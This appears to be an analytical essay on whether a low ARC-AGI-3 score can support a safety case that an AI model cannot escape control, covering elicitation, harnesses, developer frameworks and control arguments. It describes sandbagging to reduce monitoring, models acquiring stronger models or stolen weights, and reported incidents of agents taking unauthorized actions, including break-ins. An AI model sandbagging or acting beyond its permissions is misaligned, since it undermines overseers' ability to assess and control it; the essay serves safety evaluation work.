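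To build an inability argument, testers first list the strategies that the model, or a person using it, could follow to cause a catastrophe. Trying these out would be dangerous, so the testers design proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that any model capable of the strategies should be able to do. If the model fails these tasks even after training on them, and will keep failing for as long as it is in use, it can't carry out the strategies on the list. The list must also be thorough enough that neither the model nor its users are likely to find a strategy the testers missed.

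Clymer and colleagues mention Chollet's 2019 paper among existing evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so using a novelty test as a proxy task is not far-fetched. The company would have to show that ARC-AGI-3 measures an ability that escape requires, that the testers elicited the model's best performance, and that the result will continue to hold.

### What does a score of 5% mean?

Very different models could score 5%, because the score depends on both how many levels a model completes and how few actions it needs.

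- One model completes every level of every game, but takes 4.5 times as many actions as people: (1 / 4.5)² ≈ 5%.
- Another plays one game in 20 as efficiently as people and can't complete a single level of the others.
- A third completes only the first, easy level of each game, with 15% more actions than people: 1/15 × (1 / 1.15)² ≈ 5%.

The model that solves every level slowly is the kind of persistent agent that worries threat modelers, yet if it needed slightly more actions, the official limit would reduce its score to zero. A regulator should therefore ask how many levels the model can complete without a limit on its actions.

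If the company shows that its model gets stuck after the first level however long it tries, that supports calling the model safe only if every model able to escape would get further. A single model that fails the test but still causes the harm would refute that claim. Claude Opus 4.7's break-in at a real company has probably already refuted it for unauthorized actions. For lasting escape, no one has found a counterexample or shown that the claim holds.

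Clymer and colleagues suggest proxy tasks that are much closer to the harm. For example, to test whether a system could support itself online, testers could check whether it can set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. A model could easily do that and still be very bad at unfamiliar games.

### Practice spoils the test

Testers looking for a dangerous ability should give the model as much help as they can. Clymer and colleagues call further training on human demonstrations the current gold standard. They consider failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence of inability, because that method rewards only what the model happens to try. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers' policies call for tests that bring out a model's full capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of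 any one-time attempt to bring them out as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better software and techniques may come later.

But this kind of help defeats the purpose of a novelty test. Suppose the company trains its model on a thousand similar games and its score rises from 5% to 60%. By Chollet's definition, the model need not have become any more intelligent, so the company could rightly insist that 5% was the better measure of its fluid intelligence. A regulator judging safety should still give more weight to the 60%, because anyone with the model's weights could give it the same training.

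A better harness, the software around the model, can raise the score without any further training. If the company's model gained as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did with its memory features on, its score would rise from 5% to about 25%. Clymer and colleagues think testers will probably not find the best harness for a given task, so testers have to leave a margin for improvements.

Using the score in a safety case would also change the incentives around the test. Companies normally have a reason to score as high as they can on a benchmark. If a low score meant less monitoring, a company would have a reason to test its model with a poor harness, and a model could reduce its own monitoring by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

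### How long would the result last?

Even a fair test can go out of date, because customers may build better harnesses after the release and the company may train the model further. The model might also get help from a stronger one, by paying for access or by installing it, as agents did in Palisade's experiment. Once the stronger model was running, the original model's score would hardly matter. Clymer and colleagues list stealing the weights of a more powerful AI system as one dangerous strategy. Their proxy task for this is to find weaknesses in a login system when given the relevant information, a familiar job for a model trained in computer security.

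Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which developers can measure by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. Even a score of 5% may not leave a wide margin for long, since OpenAI's official scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose eightfold between July and September 2026. Those scores belong to two different models, so they don't show that a single model would improve that fast. But a company that had promised regulators a year of low scores from its whole product line could have been wrong within months.

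A safety case can deal with this by stating what would invalidate it. OpenAI says it documents the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold. For the 5% model, these would include a better harness, further training and access to a stronger model. Clymer and colleagues want outside auditors to keep checking and to withdraw approval if the case fails. Both approaches work only while the company controls the weights. Once it publishes them, nobody can recall the copies, so the original case has to cover whatever anyone might do with the model later.

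### What a low score is good for

None of this makes the 5% worthless. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model could hold out against determined defenders for a long time. Suppose also that 80% of models unable to do this would score 5% or less, compared with 20% of models able to do it. After the low score, the reviewer's estimate should fall to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 2.7%

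Escaping to poorly defended computers takes less improvisation, so perhaps 60% of the models able to do it would score that low. The same calculation then lowers the estimate only from 10% to 7.7%. The numbers are invented, but the score should count for more in scenarios that demand more novelty. To lower the estimate to 0.1% without other evidence, the reviewer would have to believe that fewer than one in 100 capable models would score so low, and nobody has the data to support that.

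A low novelty score could also support the argument that a model is unlikely to devise a harmful strategy its testers had not considered. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers test a model's planning ability to make this argument. Inventing a plan that nobody has described is close to what fluid intelligence means, so the score is more relevant here than anywhere else in the safety case.

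A model can surprise its developers without inventing anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

Inability arguments of any kind will probably stop working as AI systems improve. Clymer and colleagues think these arguments can be strong for weak models, but they expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, could also support and copy itself online. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) similarly predicts that future systems will exceed the capability threshold these arguments depend on.

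### A canary for general intelligence

In April 2026, Semafor suggested that ARC-AGI-3 could be a useful "canary in the coalmine" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), because Chollet had told Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress toward it. Nvidia's chief executive was already saying that AGI had arrived. Within half a year, scores had risen sharply. By Chollet's standard this was real progress toward AGI, though his foundation did not conclude that AGI had arrived.

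ARC-AGI-3 scores would give early warning of loss of control only if they rose before systems became dangerous. But agents were already taking unauthorized actions in April and May 2026, while scores were still very low.

Those incidents were not loss of control, and novelty scores might be a better warning sign in a more demanding scenario. An AI system trying to seize power against resistance would face many new obstacles, so scores might well rise before any system could succeed. But people could also hand over their decisions to systems that are very good at familiar tasks and score poorly on novelty, and in that case the scores would give no warning.

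A sudden rise in benchmark scores can also serve as a warning only once, because scores near the maximum have no room for another jump. Such a rise is a good reason to repeat the tests of replication and evasion, but low scores don't justify skipping those tests.

### What developers measure instead

The leading developers have written frameworks that list which abilities would require stronger safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

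OpenAI has two frameworks: the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to meet legal requirements, and the *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out its own approach. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains how OpenAI sorts the risks. The table compares OpenAI's frameworks with Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

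| Framework | Abilities relevant to loss of control | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, governance | Three tiers, based on autonomy, deception and potential for unsanctioned action | The top tier includes acquiring resources "against active countermeasures" |
| OpenAI, preparedness | Self-improvement is a tracked risk; long-range autonomy is a topic for research | A topic for research |
| Google | Enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control; speeding up or automating AI research | No level of its own, though security measures also guard against a model copying itself out |
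| Anthropic | Sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely; automating AI research | An earlier version required tighter security for models able to survive and replicate online |

None of these thresholds is a score on a test of fluid intelligence. AISI and METR also mostly test tasks closely related to the harm, such as replication, hacking and long technical jobs.

Google and Anthropic both allow for arguments that a model is safe because of what it cannot do. Google accepts the risk of a model that reaches none of its capability levels, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. Anthropic writes that a developer's first case against sabotage may "rely heavily on capability limitations". These limitations are specific, such as being unable to sabotage work unnoticed. However, Google uses general benchmarks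 to help decide whether a new version of a model needs a full reassessment, and a novelty score could reasonably serve the same purpose.

Some thresholds cover dangerous tasks that involve novelty. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This threshold applies whether Astra does so by insight, by stored technique or by trying thousands of things.

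The thresholds also have weaknesses. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for the risks of self-improvement. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to tracking replication only when it accompanies another specific risk. It also calls it "doomed" to defend only against moves that can be described in detail, which is a fair warning about any safety case that starts from a list of strategies. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework after the break-in at Hugging Face.

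OpenAI has moved toward control arguments. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage of development or use. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These precautions make sense only if the company thinks its models might be able to escape without them. Clymer and colleagues had expected developers to rely first on inability arguments and then, as models became more powerful, on control arguments.

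OpenAI has also proposed a general measure for comparing models, though it is not a novelty test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants companies to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word or word fragment a probability *p*, its loss on that prediction is −ln *p*, and its average loss is the logarithm of its perplexity. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the average loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerge below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, those losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37% and 45% for the correct continuation.

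Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on perplexity limits they won't cross until they can monitor their models well enough. He expects further abilities to appear as the score approaches 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Developers could therefore use perplexity to decide when to look for new dangers, but not where to look. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he did not set a first limit, and that Microsoft's AI chief said different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

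Perplexity isn't a measure of fluid intelligence either, since a model can predict text better simply by storing more patterns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure among others, but says it essentially measures pretraining. It would therefore miss gains from later training or a better harness, either of which could undo the case for the 5% model. The news agency RBC-Ukraine describes a later proposal in which OpenAI accepted that intelligence scores alone don't guarantee that people can control a system. To pass the proposal's first limit, a developer would have to show that it can monitor its models' behaviour well enough, which the company with the 5% model hoped to avoid.
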